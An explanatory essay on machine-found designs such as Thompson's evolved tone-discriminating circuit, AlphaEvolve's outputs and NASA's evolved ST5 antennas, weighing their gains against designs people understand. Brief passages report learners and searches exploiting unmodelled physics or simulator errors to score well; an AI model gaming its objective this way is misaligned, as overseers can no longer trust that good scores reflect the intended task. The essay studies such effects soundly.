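# Machine-Found Designs That Outperformed Ones People Understand

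## What makes a design illegible, and how its advantage is measured

A machine-found design is a circuit, antenna, program, game strategy or controller produced by an automatic process that generates candidates and scores them, rather than by someone reasoning from known principles. Engineers have worked this way for decades, and in some fields the results now outperform good human work, although the people who ran the process cannot explain why the designs perform better. The electrical engineer Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton uses deep learning to lay out wireless chips, starting from the performance it wants and working backwards. Princeton University (2025) describes the resulting layouts as defying intuition while outperforming traditional chips. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta says people "cannot really understand them, but they can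 work better." AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving computer code, proposed a circuit that the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it into the silicon of its next AI processors (Google DeepMind, 2026).

If designs like these beat understandable ones by a wide margin, insisting on understanding means giving up a lot of performance. Jan Leike discusses the commercial side of a similar problem in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay on what developers give up to make a language model behave as they intend. He argues that in a competitive market even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive, because customers can switch to a rival that did not accept the loss. A chip maker who held back a faster circuit until somebody could explain it would face the same pressure. If the margin is thin, there is little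 excuse for using a design nobody can explain.

A design is legible if a competent engineer can explain how it works well enough to predict how it will behave when conditions or parts change. It is illegible if engineers can build and test it but nobody can yet explain it that well. An illegible design can become legible years after its discovery, when someone explains it, even though the design itself hasn't changed.

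In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that "interpretability" has no agreed technical meaning and distinguishes two things people often mean by it: that a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time (simulatability), and that each part has its own intuitive explanation (decomposability). The engineer's test is less strict than simulatability, since no one steps through every gate of a processor, but stricter than decomposability, because parts can each be clear while their interaction is not. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use "legibility" more narrowly, to mean that a reader can easily check whether an answer is right, however the model reached it.

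### Four ways to be illegible

The most familiar illegible design is the neural network, whose behaviour is determined by millions of learned numbers. An engineer can read them all and still be unable to predict how the network will respond to an unfamiliar input, because no single number has a meaning on its own.

A very short design can be just as opaque. AlphaEvolve found a matrix multiplication scheme, essentially a set of coefficients, that improved on a method from 1969. According to *ResearchEVO* (2026), no human can explain why those coefficients work as well as they do. That paper promotes a rival system, which is a reason to discount its claim somewhat, but short designs that nobody can explain do exist. Anyone can verify such a scheme by multiplying it out, but doing so doesn't show how to find the next one.

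Some designs depend on physical effects that the designer's model leaves out. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes learners that break the intended constraints of their environment and do things their developers had thought impossible. A search run on real hardware can do this by using physical effects missing from the model. The best-known example is Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit for telling two tones apart. Its circuit diagram is misleading because it doesn't show what causes the circuit's behaviour.

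Size alone can also make a design illegible. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because a rule list can be so unwieldy, or a tree so deep, that a compact neural network would be easier to understand. A reader may understand every line of such a design and still be unable to keep enough of it in mind to predict what it will do.

These failings need different remedies. Better measurement may reveal an unmodelled physical effect, the matrix coefficients need a mathematical theory to explain them, and a rule list that is too long may need only a good summary.

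Machine-found designs can also be legible. AlphaEvolve produced a rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. DeepMind describes the rule as simple, human-readable code and counts that as an operational advantage, while *ResearchEVO* calls the same scheduling work a black-box improvement. Both have an interest in promoting their own work, but DeepMind's engineers also have to debug the code.

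### How search and learning produce a design

All of these methods try to raise a score, called the objective. In evolutionary search, a program starts with a population of candidate designs, often poor ones, and scores each against the objective. It keeps mostly the better ones, alters or recombines them to make new candidates, and repeats the cycle, sometimes for thousands of rounds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) likens the engineering use of this method to directed breeding. In AlphaEvolve, a large language model writes the alterations, so they are sensible edits to a program rather than the random ones older systems made. Fixed code then runs and scores each new program, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes. That project mostly evolved programs that were themselves search procedures, so the final mathematical object came from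 a search that another search had written, and the human users were two steps removed from how it was found.

Reinforcement learning suits problems where a system must act repeatedly. The learner tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and gradually adjusts its policy to collect more reward over the long run. The policy is the rule that maps what the learner observes to what it does next. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses reward for breaking it, but isn't told how to grip the mug.

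Gradient-based optimisation works on designs that a list of adjustable numbers can describe. Write the list as θ and the objective as J(θ). The computer calculates, for every number at once, how much the score would rise if that number went up slightly, and then moves all of them a small step in the improving direction:

θ ← θ + η∇J(θ)

where η sets the size of the step. The method needs a score that changes smoothly with the numbers, which evolutionary search does not, but it copes with millions of them. Modern reinforcement learning generally uses it to train the network that holds the policy.

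None of these procedures scores whether a person can follow the result, so a search for fast programs will keep one whether or not anybody understands it. When the result is readable, that is usually because of the candidates someone chose to search. For example, a rule like Borg's can come from a search over short programs in ordinary code, but not from a search over network weights. Someone can also add legibility to the objective or restrict the search to legible candidates, but the question is how much performance that would sacrifice.

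### Headline gain and price of legibility

The headline gain is how much better a machine-found design performs than the baseline, which is the human design its makers compared it with. The legibility tax is how much better the best available design performs than the best legible one, given the same objective and comparable search effort.

Suppose a hand-written routine takes 100 milliseconds and a machine finds a version that takes 80 (these numbers are invented). Nobody can follow the machine's version, but a programmer studies it, spots one useful idea, and uses it to write a readable routine that takes 82.

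- Headline gain: (100 − 80) / 100 = 20%.
- Price of legibility: (82 − 80) / 80 = 2.5%.

Of the 20 milliseconds saved, 18 did not depend on illegibility. But before the programmer wrote the new legible routine, the best legible one was the old one, and anyone measuring the advantage of illegibility then would have got 25%. The measured advantage therefore tends to be too high until someone has tried hard to write a legible alternative. It can also be too low, if there is a faster illegible version that nobody has found yet.

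The readable routine's speed also came from automatic search. A firm that banned such search would still have a routine that takes 100 milliseconds. If a legible design is only slightly worse, that is a reason to ship it, but not a reason to stop searching for illegible ones. A 2.5% difference is also not necessarily small, since Google thought 0.7% of its computing was worth having.

Something close to this example has happened with language models. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check, and it reached about 60% accuracy, while a model trained only for correctness reached about 80%. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one model purely to get answers right and a second to rewrite its solutions in checkable form without changing the answer. The solver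 scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, so the rewriting lost almost no accuracy. Their own version of the earlier single-model method scored 22.3%, though they concede that it may have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow, and making an answer checkable falls well short of explaining a design.

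Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, put the idea in mathematical form for predictive models. Let c(m) be the cost, or error, of a model m, and L(m) a measure of how hard the model is to interpret. The task is to

minimise c(m) subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ

for a chosen limit ℓ. Tightening ℓ and watching the lowest achievable cost rise traces out the price. For L they begin with countable stand-ins, such as the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model or of splits in a decision tree. Such counts are convenient, but AlphaEvolve's matrix scheme shows the trouble with them, since an artefact can be short and still lack any known rationale.

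The gap this formula measures need not be positive. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin calls the necessary trade-off a myth, at least for data with meaningful features, and writes that in some projects more interpretability led to better accuracy. Strictly speaking, a legible design cannot beat the best design overall, because the best is chosen from all designs, including legible ones. Rudin's cases suggest instead that people often stop well short of the best design, and that understanding a model helps them notice when they have.

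### What can distort the figures

The most common and best-documented fault in these comparisons is a weak baseline. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics. Of the 76 that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, rough learned solver with a slow, very accurate standard one, although the standard solver can also give up accuracy for speed. Others chose an inefficient standard method. McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. They chose mainly highly cited papers on simple problems, so this result is not an estimate for the whole field. Estimates of how much performance is lost by requiring a legible design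 have the same fault when the legible competitor is weak. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

Unequal search effort is harder to spot. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, and two simple methods the same $20 budget on each of nine mathematical problems. Asking a language model for many programs and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. Feeding some of the working programs back in for another round did so on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Hints also made a large difference, as ShinkaEvolve found a known good circle packing in three out of three runs with expert advice in its instructions, but in only one out of three without it. On another problem,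 AlphaEvolve and all the tested methods had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After people found a better formulation, every tested method reached 0.3482.

Much of the effort behind a machine-found design is human, and comparisons seldom count it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring schemes that would steer it towards valid solutions. A hand-written baseline might also have improved if people had spent those months working on it.

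Legible designs may take longer to find. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a method that produces sparser, more readable decision trees needed up to a hundred times the computing time of the ordinary method. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) makes the general point that constraining a search can increase the computation it needs even when accuracy doesn't suffer. If both searches get the same computing time, some of this added difficulty will show up as lower performance, but if computing time is unlimited, it will show up as greater electricity use instead.

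A narrow objective can make a bad design look good. Lipton cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They were lower risk in the data because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive. The model's score on past patients did not reflect this danger. Lipton thinks the demand for interpretability arises from such gaps between the formal objective and the real consequences of using a model. If so, some of the performance that legible designs seem to give up is performance on the wrong test.

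Finally, some expenses and effort do not appear in any score. McGreivy and Hakim note that speed comparisons leave out the expense of generating training data and training the model. Debugging, maintenance and the staff time needed to produce a legible version should also be counted, though some of these count against the legible design and others against the illegible one. Leike separates development effort and delay from lost performance because the importance of each depends on the context. Lost performance can drive away customers in a competitive market. When AI systems are doing research on how to make AI behave as intended, he expects lost performance to matter less but delay to still matter.

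### What each kind of evidence can show

A case report shows that something happened at least once. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 such accounts, 16 of them newly told by the researchers involved, but picked them for being surprising, so they can't be used to estimate how often illegible designs win. Competitions give a firmer comparison because the opponent is trying to win and the organisers fix the rules beforehand, but a victory over a champion doesn't show how well a legible program might have done. Benchmarks can be repeated, but the designs that score best may have been lucky. When Gideoni and colleagues took automatically designed problem-solving programs that had looked best on three trials and re-scored them on ten, the scores fell.

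A field trial reveals drawbacks that no benchmark measures, though usually only the operator can report the results, as with Borg. Re-tests by outsiders show how much of a reported gain holds up, and occasionally also how much performance is lost by choosing a design people understand. In the seven comparisons that standard numerical methods won, specialists already understood the better solver, so choosing it sacrificed no performance. Historical patterns cover more fields and longer periods than any single trial can, but computers got faster throughout those periods and few people wrote up failed attempts.

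Only a direct experiment measures how much performance is lost by requiring legibility, because it holds the task and the effort fixed and changes whether the design must be legible. Kirchner and colleagues came near to this by training a model in two ways. They found a loss of about twenty percentage points, but that result is specific to school mathematics and to their definition of legibility, which was that people short of time could judge the answers correctly.

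## The evolved circuit that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes how an evolutionary search at the University of Sussex configured a corner of a chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit used very few parts and no clock. The claims often made in retellings, that it beat human engineers and that nobody could explain it, need qualifying, the first more than the second.

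### The chip and the task

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that users can configure after manufacture by writing bits to its memory. The chip contains a grid of small cells, and the bits set what each cell computes and which neighbouring cells it takes input from, so changing the bits changes the circuit.

Thompson used a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 × 64 cells, and ran the search on a 10 × 10 corner of it. Each cell could combine two inputs by any logical rule or use one input to choose between two others. It could also pass a neighbour's signal straight through. A string of 1,800 bits described the corner, which allows 2^1800 configurations, a number with 542 digits. No configuration could damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

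The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed the circuit neither a clock, which would have given it a regular beat to measure the tone against, nor an external resistor and capacitor. He concedes that either would have made the task trivially easy. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one tone repeats every 1 millisecond and the other every 0.1 milliseconds, so the cells had to distinguish intervals around 100,000 times longer than their own delays. He writes that many people thought it could not work.

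### How the search ran

The search started from 50 random bit strings. For each one, a desktop computer reset the chip, loaded the bits and played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, five of each frequency. An integrator, which adds up voltage over time, measured the output during each burst. Write i_t for its reading on burst t, S₁ for the five 1 kHz bursts and S₁₀ for the five 10 kHz bursts. The score was

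fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ Σ_{t∈S₁} i_t − k₂ Σ_{t∈S₁₀} i_t |

with k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973. It rewards any difference between the average output for one tone and the average output for the other, in either direction.

Thompson chose the odd-looking constants by measurement so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would score zero. With both constants set to 1, small quirks in the integration gave these useless circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them. An earlier scoring method, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, failed completely. Thompson therefore put a fair amount of design work into the objective rather than the circuit itself.

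For each new generation, the program copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. It spliced two parents together with probability 0.7 and flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. Each trial took five seconds, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

None of the random starting circuits could do the task. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input, and by generation 1,100 it held a nearly steady 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone while still copying the 10 kHz tone. Later generations lost this partial solution. Around generation 2,550, the output waveforms, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100, and from then on the output switched cleanly between 0 volts for 1 kHz and 5 volts for 10 kHz.

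The waveforms look absurd because a logic gate is a small, powerful amplifier. Digital designers follow rules about feedback and timing that keep each gate fully on or fully off whenever its value matters, so they can ignore the voltages in between. The search followed no such rules and produced an analogue circuit made of digital parts.

### Which cells mattered

Thompson first traced every path through wires and cells that could end at the output, and found that only about half the circuit lay on one. He then used a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output at 0 or 1, scored the circuit again with a longer test than the search had used, and kept the clamp if the score had not dropped. Repeating this built up the largest set of cells that he could clamp together without lowering the score. In the top-left corner, each cell's effect was too small to show in the score, but the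 effects added up, so he finished that part by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

Thirty-two cells were left. Path-tracing had ruled out a few of them because no wire led from their outputs to the circuit's output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse. A designer working from the circuit diagram would have deleted them as unnecessary. Thompson suspected that they influenced their immediate neighbours through the shared power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

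Thompson counted 32 cells in the circuit, and he tested cells by holding them at a constant value, not by cutting their power. One popular version gives 37 gates, five of them disconnected, and says that the circuit stops working if those five lose power. Freezing one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner had only a small effect, such as a stray pulse or a slight delay before the output changed, though any effect from an unconnected cell is strange. Freezing the one at the bottom right crippled the circuit, but two working connections ran through that cell on their way elsewhere, so it was not really disconnected.

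### Heat, cold and a change of place

During the search, the chip's case was at 31 °C, give or take five degrees. At that temperature, the final circuit gave a steady high output for anything above 4.5 kHz and a steady low one for anything below 1.6 kHz, which left a comfortable margin for both tones. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. These changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched, because the circuit's timing depended entirely on the physical properties of its parts, which vary with temperature. At 43.0 °C, the output for the high tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment, and at 23.5 °C, the output for the low tone jumped briefly to 5 volts.

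He also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had performed best in the original region lost about 7% of its score. Another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. When he and his colleague Paul Layzell later loaded the circuit onto another chip of the same model, it performed worse than on the original. The common claim that it worked on only one chip is therefore too strong, although its performance varied too much for any manufacturer to accept it.

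### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and Layzell later analyzed the circuit and found that it responds to the length of a single high pulse, which is the half of each cycle when the input is high. This pulse lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the main feedback loops stop and their gates stay at fixed values until the pulse ends. Within 200 nanoseconds of the end, the output takes the right value for a pulse of that length, so something on the chip had kept track of the time even though all the gates appeared to be static.

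The researchers did not believe this at first and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to the chip's pins, one at a time, and saw none of them change. They built a small detector from two spare cells to catch pulses too brief to see from outside, and it detected none. A simulation of the circuit never worked, and neither did a copy built from separate chips.

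They found a better clue in the history of the search. The first ancestor to respond to frequency oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, so their logic could not explain the difference.

Thompson and Layzell could eventually describe the circuit as three parts. The first starts to oscillate when a pulse ends, and its starting state depends on how long the pulse lasted. The other two turn the first hundred nanoseconds or so of that oscillation into a steady output, and Thompson and Layzell understood them well enough to reproduce this in simulation. They also had a reasonable explanation for the unconnected cells, which all sit on or beside the signal paths out of the first part. The delays on those paths are critical, and changing them in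 simulation had much the same effect as freezing the cells. They never found how the pulse length sets the first part's starting state. They ruled out self-heating, circulating pulses and gates stuck between 0 and 1, and guessed that a stray capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* argues that a circuit people cannot fully understand is hard, perhaps impossible, to verify fully. That seems right, but Thompson and Layzell's partial account settled one practical worry. An analogue circuit with feedback can behave well for weeks and then switch permanently to another behaviour, and the five-second tests used in a search would never reveal this. Thompson and Layzell judged such a failure highly unlikely here because every high half-cycle forces the circuit back to the same fixed logic state. By the definition of legibility used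 so far, the circuit is therefore legible in some respects and not in others. An engineer can predict that it will probably not go wrong after a month of use, but not how well it will run on the next chip.

### Selecting for robustness

An obvious objection is that the circuit is small only because it is fragile. Thompson answered that the search had scored every candidate in one corner of one chip at roughly one temperature, so nobody should expect the result to work under other conditions. For engineers who want tolerance, he proposed making it part of the objective by testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and rewarding circuits that worked on all of them.

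Thompson later used five chips, an approach he reported in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). He listed the conditions that had upset the first circuit, including temperature, supply voltage, differences in manufacture, the load on the output and position on the chip. He then continued evolving the old population on five FPGAs held at the limits of those conditions. Some robustness evolved in four cases out of five, a result that Gordon and Bentley summarise in their review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*. Thompson and Layzell (2000) returned to the problem in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*.

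This is a decent reply to the claim that evolved circuits must be fragile. It gets a little support from an earlier experiment in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, where Thompson, Harvey and Husbands evolved a wall-avoiding robot controller that tolerated single faults in its memory. But four out of five is a small sample, and what Gordon and Bentley call "a level of robustness" falls short of a guaranteed operating range. Their account also gives no cell count. If the robust circuits needed twice as many cells, much of the first circuit's compactness came from exploiting conditions that a product could not rely on.

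Another possible solution is to evolve the circuit again wherever it has to work. The 100 generations that repaired the circuit in its new position would take about seven hours at five seconds a trial. That is far too long for a cheap mass-produced part, but it could suit a machine that nobody can reach. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes the idea for space missions, where electronics would redesign themselves in place as temperatures become extreme. A more modest use of the same method is to tune a design that people already understand. Gordon and Bentley cite a case in which evolution corrected manufacturing differences in mobile-phone filters, so that makers could use cheaper components.

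### The evolved radio

Other evolved circuits besides the tone discriminator have used physics that their designers left out. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, complains that test equipment can reach only a small region of an FPGA. His alternative was a board of programmable switches into which he could plug ordinary components. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe how he used the board to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. The target frequency was 25 kHz.

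Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones could change the frequency by up to 30%, and simulated versions did not oscillate.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. These circuits earned the reward by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The copper tracks on the board acted as an aerial, and the signals stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond test to score well. The circuits failed as oscillators because their output was weak and its frequency jumped about. They are still impressive, because the search had not been given a radio receiver or instructed to build one.

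Some evolved circuits also depended on the equipment around them. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because it gave them a path to ground. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

A search run in simulation has the same problem, because it can exploit the simulator's mistakes. According to Gordon and Bentley, John Koza's group evolved many analogue circuits in a standard simulator but could not build them, for reasons such as the extremely high currents the simulator allowed. They also describe a remedy from Adrian Stoica and colleagues, who scored some candidates in each generation in simulation and the rest on real hardware. This favours circuits that work in both, and so discourages reliance on effects that the simulator's developers did not know about.

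Bird and Layzell accept that constraining a search would make its circuits easier to understand, but they think it would also give up any advantages of unconventional design, such as the discovery of new kinds of sensor. The radio is evidence that an unconstrained search can find something new. It gives little reason to think such designs perform better, because it did the task Layzell had set less well than the circuits that simply oscillated.

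### Attempts on modern chips

Work of this kind nearly stopped when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, explain that the series was unusual because the format of its configuration bits was published. Later manufacturers kept their formats secret or encrypted them, and it is hard to evolve configuration bits without knowing what they do. Hobbyist-style reverse engineering of another chip, the Lattice iCE40, had made its format public by 2015, which allowed the work to resume.

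Whitley and colleagues used 96 blocks of that chip with no clock. They first evolved a circuit to vary its output voltage as much as possible, and then a pulse oscillator modelled on one of Thompson's earlier experiments. The oscillator reached its target frequency, though repeated measurements differed from it by up to 100 Hz. It did much worse on three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third ran at roughly 30 kHz with a different waveform. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, but the circuit later recovered. After refrigeration, it gave no output for several minutes, then recovered once it had warmed up.

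They had also made a simple oscillator by hand, a clockless circuit that people understand, by joining the blocks in sequence. It ran on all four chips they tried, and its frequency varied modestly between them, from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. The comparison is limited because the two circuits did different jobs, but it suggests that the lack of a clock explains only part of the evolved circuit's fragility, and that the rest comes from whatever else that circuit relied on.

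They had not reproduced the tone discriminator itself by March 2021. They were still working on it and warned that each experiment takes far longer than the ones they had finished. *Evolution in Materio* reports a looser version, evolved in a physical material instead of an FPGA, that separated 100 Hz from 5 kHz, though some attempts failed.

### Whether it outperformed a human design

Thompson never built a human-designed circuit to compare with the evolved one. He thought it reasonable to claim that the evolved circuit used significantly less silicon than a human designer would need for the same problem, but added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". He and Layzell later repeated the claim, again without measuring a competing design. The circuit is surprisingly small, but there is no measured gain over a human design to report.

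The right baseline for comparison is also unclear. If a clock is allowed, the task is easy, and a design that people understand is routine. That design would probably take more silicon once the clock is counted, but it would also work on any chip of the model across the range of conditions that the manufacturer guarantees. Gordon and Bentley explain that designers get this guarantee in return for treating amplifiers as perfect logic gates. Thompson's circuit was tuned to one chip and worked perfectly over a range of about ten degrees. Comparing the two designs on size alone ignores reliability across chips and conditions, which is most of what the human design is for.

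A fairer comparison is with a circuit designed by an engineer who is also not given a clock or outside parts. The engineer might make a loop of cells that oscillates by itself, use it as a rough clock, and count its cycles during each pulse with a chain of stages that each halve the frequency. With delays of a few nanoseconds per cell, about a dozen stages should be enough to tell a 50-microsecond pulse from a 500-microsecond one. By this rough, untested estimate, the whole circuit would need a few dozen cells, which is in the same range as Thompson's 32 and might fit in the same 10 × 10 corner. Its timing would also drift with temperature, but it could tolerate this because the two pulse lengths differ by a factor of ten and the hand-made oscillator of Whitley and colleagues varied by only 6% between chips.

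Thompson's search did not reward circuits for using fewer cells, so there may be smaller circuits that work but that people can't understand. To measure how many extra cells an understandable design needs, somebody would have to evolve circuits that work across a full range of chips, temperatures and voltages, with a reward for using fewer cells, and compare their cell counts with that of a circuit an engineer designed by hand for the same range.

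## Antennas, photonic parts and chip circuits found by search

Unlike Thompson's circuit, the evolved antennas for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission could be compared with a human design, because a contractor worked on the same job while the evolutionary search was under way. ST5's three satellites measured how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. Each was about half a metre across, weighed around 25 kilograms with fuel, and had one antenna on top and another underneath.

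### The contractor's antenna for ST5

Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) list the antenna's requirements in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*. Each antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz. Its gain, meaning the strength of its signal in a given direction, had to be at least 0 dBic at every angle from 40° to 80° away from its axis, all the way round. A gain of 0 dBic equals that of an imaginary antenna that radiates a circularly polarised wave equally in all directions. The antenna also had to reflect little power back down its feed line, as measured by the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which is 1 when no power is reflected. The limits were 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving.

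The contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, designed a quadrifilar helix, which is four wires wound around a common axis. Mission managers had also issued a "desired" pattern with more gain near the horizon, rising to 4 dBic at 90°, and the laboratory aimed for that. Its helix therefore did not strictly meet the stated minimum, but the managers accepted it. The evolutionary search team aimed only for the minimum, so the two teams were solving slightly different problems.

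### How the search built an antenna

Lohn and colleagues ran two searches for an antenna with four identical arms, each a quarter-turn from the next, so each search only had to find one arm. The searches differed in their encoding, which is how each represented an arm.

The first encoding represented an arm as a short program. One command added a piece of wire of a given length and radius in the current direction, and three others rotated that direction about the x, y or z axis. The program could fork, which made the wire fork at the same point. The second encoding listed the coordinates of the bends in an unforked wire, so an arm of four straight segments needed twelve numbers.

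The first search minimised a product of three penalties:

F = V × G × N

V combined the VSWR at the two frequencies. It rose three times as steeply once a value came close to its limit, and it gave no credit for going below 1.1. For G and N, the program sampled the gain g every 5° around the antenna, at angles from 40° to 90° off its axis:

G = 1 + 0.1 Σ max(0, 0.5 − g)

N = 1 + 0.1 × (number of samples with gain below 0.01 dBic)

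The mission required a gain of only 0 dBic, so the target of 0.5 dBic left a margin for simulation errors. The second search left out VSWR and added up the squared shortfalls from 3 dBic.

The first antenna search selected for robustness in simulation, much as Thompson's later work did with five chips. It scored each candidate several times, adding small random errors to the joint angles and wire radii each time, and kept the worst score. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

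The simulator, NEC4, calculated how each set of wires would radiate. To save time, Lohn and colleagues treated the spacecraft as an infinite metal sheet during the search, then checked the good designs on a plate the size of the satellite's top. They built the best antenna from each search and reported measurements of the forked one, ST5-3-10, taken in an anechoic chamber (a room lined to absorb reflections). Its measured VSWR was slightly over the limit. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment, which they expected to correct, and described the antenna as fully compliant.

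### A new orbit and a new antenna

ST5-3-10 never flew, because NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit while the antenna was going through flight tests. The antennas now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40° of the axis. An antenna with four symmetrical arms radiates nothing straight along its axis, so no shape in that family could meet the new requirement. Linden, Hornby and colleagues switched to a single arm and banned forks, which had been hard to build accurately. They also replaced N with a penalty for uneven gain, because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute. In less than a month they had a new antenna, ST5-33-142-7, which passed its chamber test. It went into space on 22 March 2006 as one of the mission's antennas, and they say it was the first computer-evolved hardware to do so.

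Linden and colleagues also measured antennas in pairs on a mock-up of the satellite. Two helices were 38% efficient, a helix with an evolved antenna was 80% efficient, and two evolved antennas were 93% efficient. They don't define efficiency, which normally means the share of the supplied power that an antenna radiates.

It is unclear whether this gain belongs to the antenna that flew. The evolved antenna in the caption to the measured patterns is ST5-104.33, which is neither the flight design nor ST5-3-10. The labour figures are for ST5-3-10, which took about three person-months to design and build as a first prototype, compared with five for the helix. Some of that saving came from not needing the helix's phasing circuit, but Lohn and colleagues concede that the evolved antenna's forked wires were slightly difficult to make without automated bending and soldering machines.

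The mixed pair did surprisingly well. Replacing one helix gained 42 of the 55 points, while the average of the two matched pairs would be a gain of about 27. Perhaps two helices work badly together on such a small body. If so, part of the difference between the matched pairs comes from the pairing, and the difference would be smaller on a spacecraft with one antenna.

### A shape that engineers can predict but not explain

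Lohn and colleagues describe ST5-3-10 as "organic-looking" and say that expert designers would probably not have produced it. Its program doesn't help a reader understand the design, since it uses up to a dozen rotation commands in a row where two would do. But the simulator predicted from the wire positions alone that the antenna would work, and a chamber test confirmed this, apart from the VSWR reading. An engineer can rerun the simulator to see the effect of a bent arm or a different frequency. Thompson and Layzell could not do this with the tone circuit, which never worked in simulation.

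The antenna is therefore only partly illegible. Engineers can calculate how it will behave under changed conditions, which meets the practical half of the definition, but they cannot say what each bend is for. For a spacecraft antenna, calculation seems good enough for measuring risk, because the simulator leaves out little that would affect wires in empty space.

Nobody measured how much performance is lost by limiting the antenna to a design people can understand. A fair comparison would use a quadrifilar helix whose dimensions a search had tuned for the same objective. This was feasible, because researchers had already applied evolutionary search to helices of this kind. The tuned helix might have closed most of the performance gap or hardly any of it.

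For its next antenna, built for a NASA communications satellite called TDRS-C, the same group made the search easier to understand by restricting it to a form engineers already knew. This was the Yagi, the row of rods familiar from rooftop television aerials, with crossed rods in place of single ones. An evolutionary algorithm and a simpler hill-climbing method chose only the height, the spacing and the sizes. The specification called for two types of element, one to receive and one to both transmit and receive, and the search found a single design that met the requirements for both. Linden and colleagues had no hand-designed antenna to compare it with, but replacing two designs with one was a useful simplification.

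### Inverse design of radio circuits

Engineers use the name inverse design for methods that start from a desired response and compute a shape that produces it. Write x for the shape, for instance a list of which squares in a grid contain metal. Let S(x, f) be its response at frequency f and S*(f) the response the engineer wants. The task is to

minimise Σ_f |S(x, f) − S*(f)|² over all shapes x that a factory can make.

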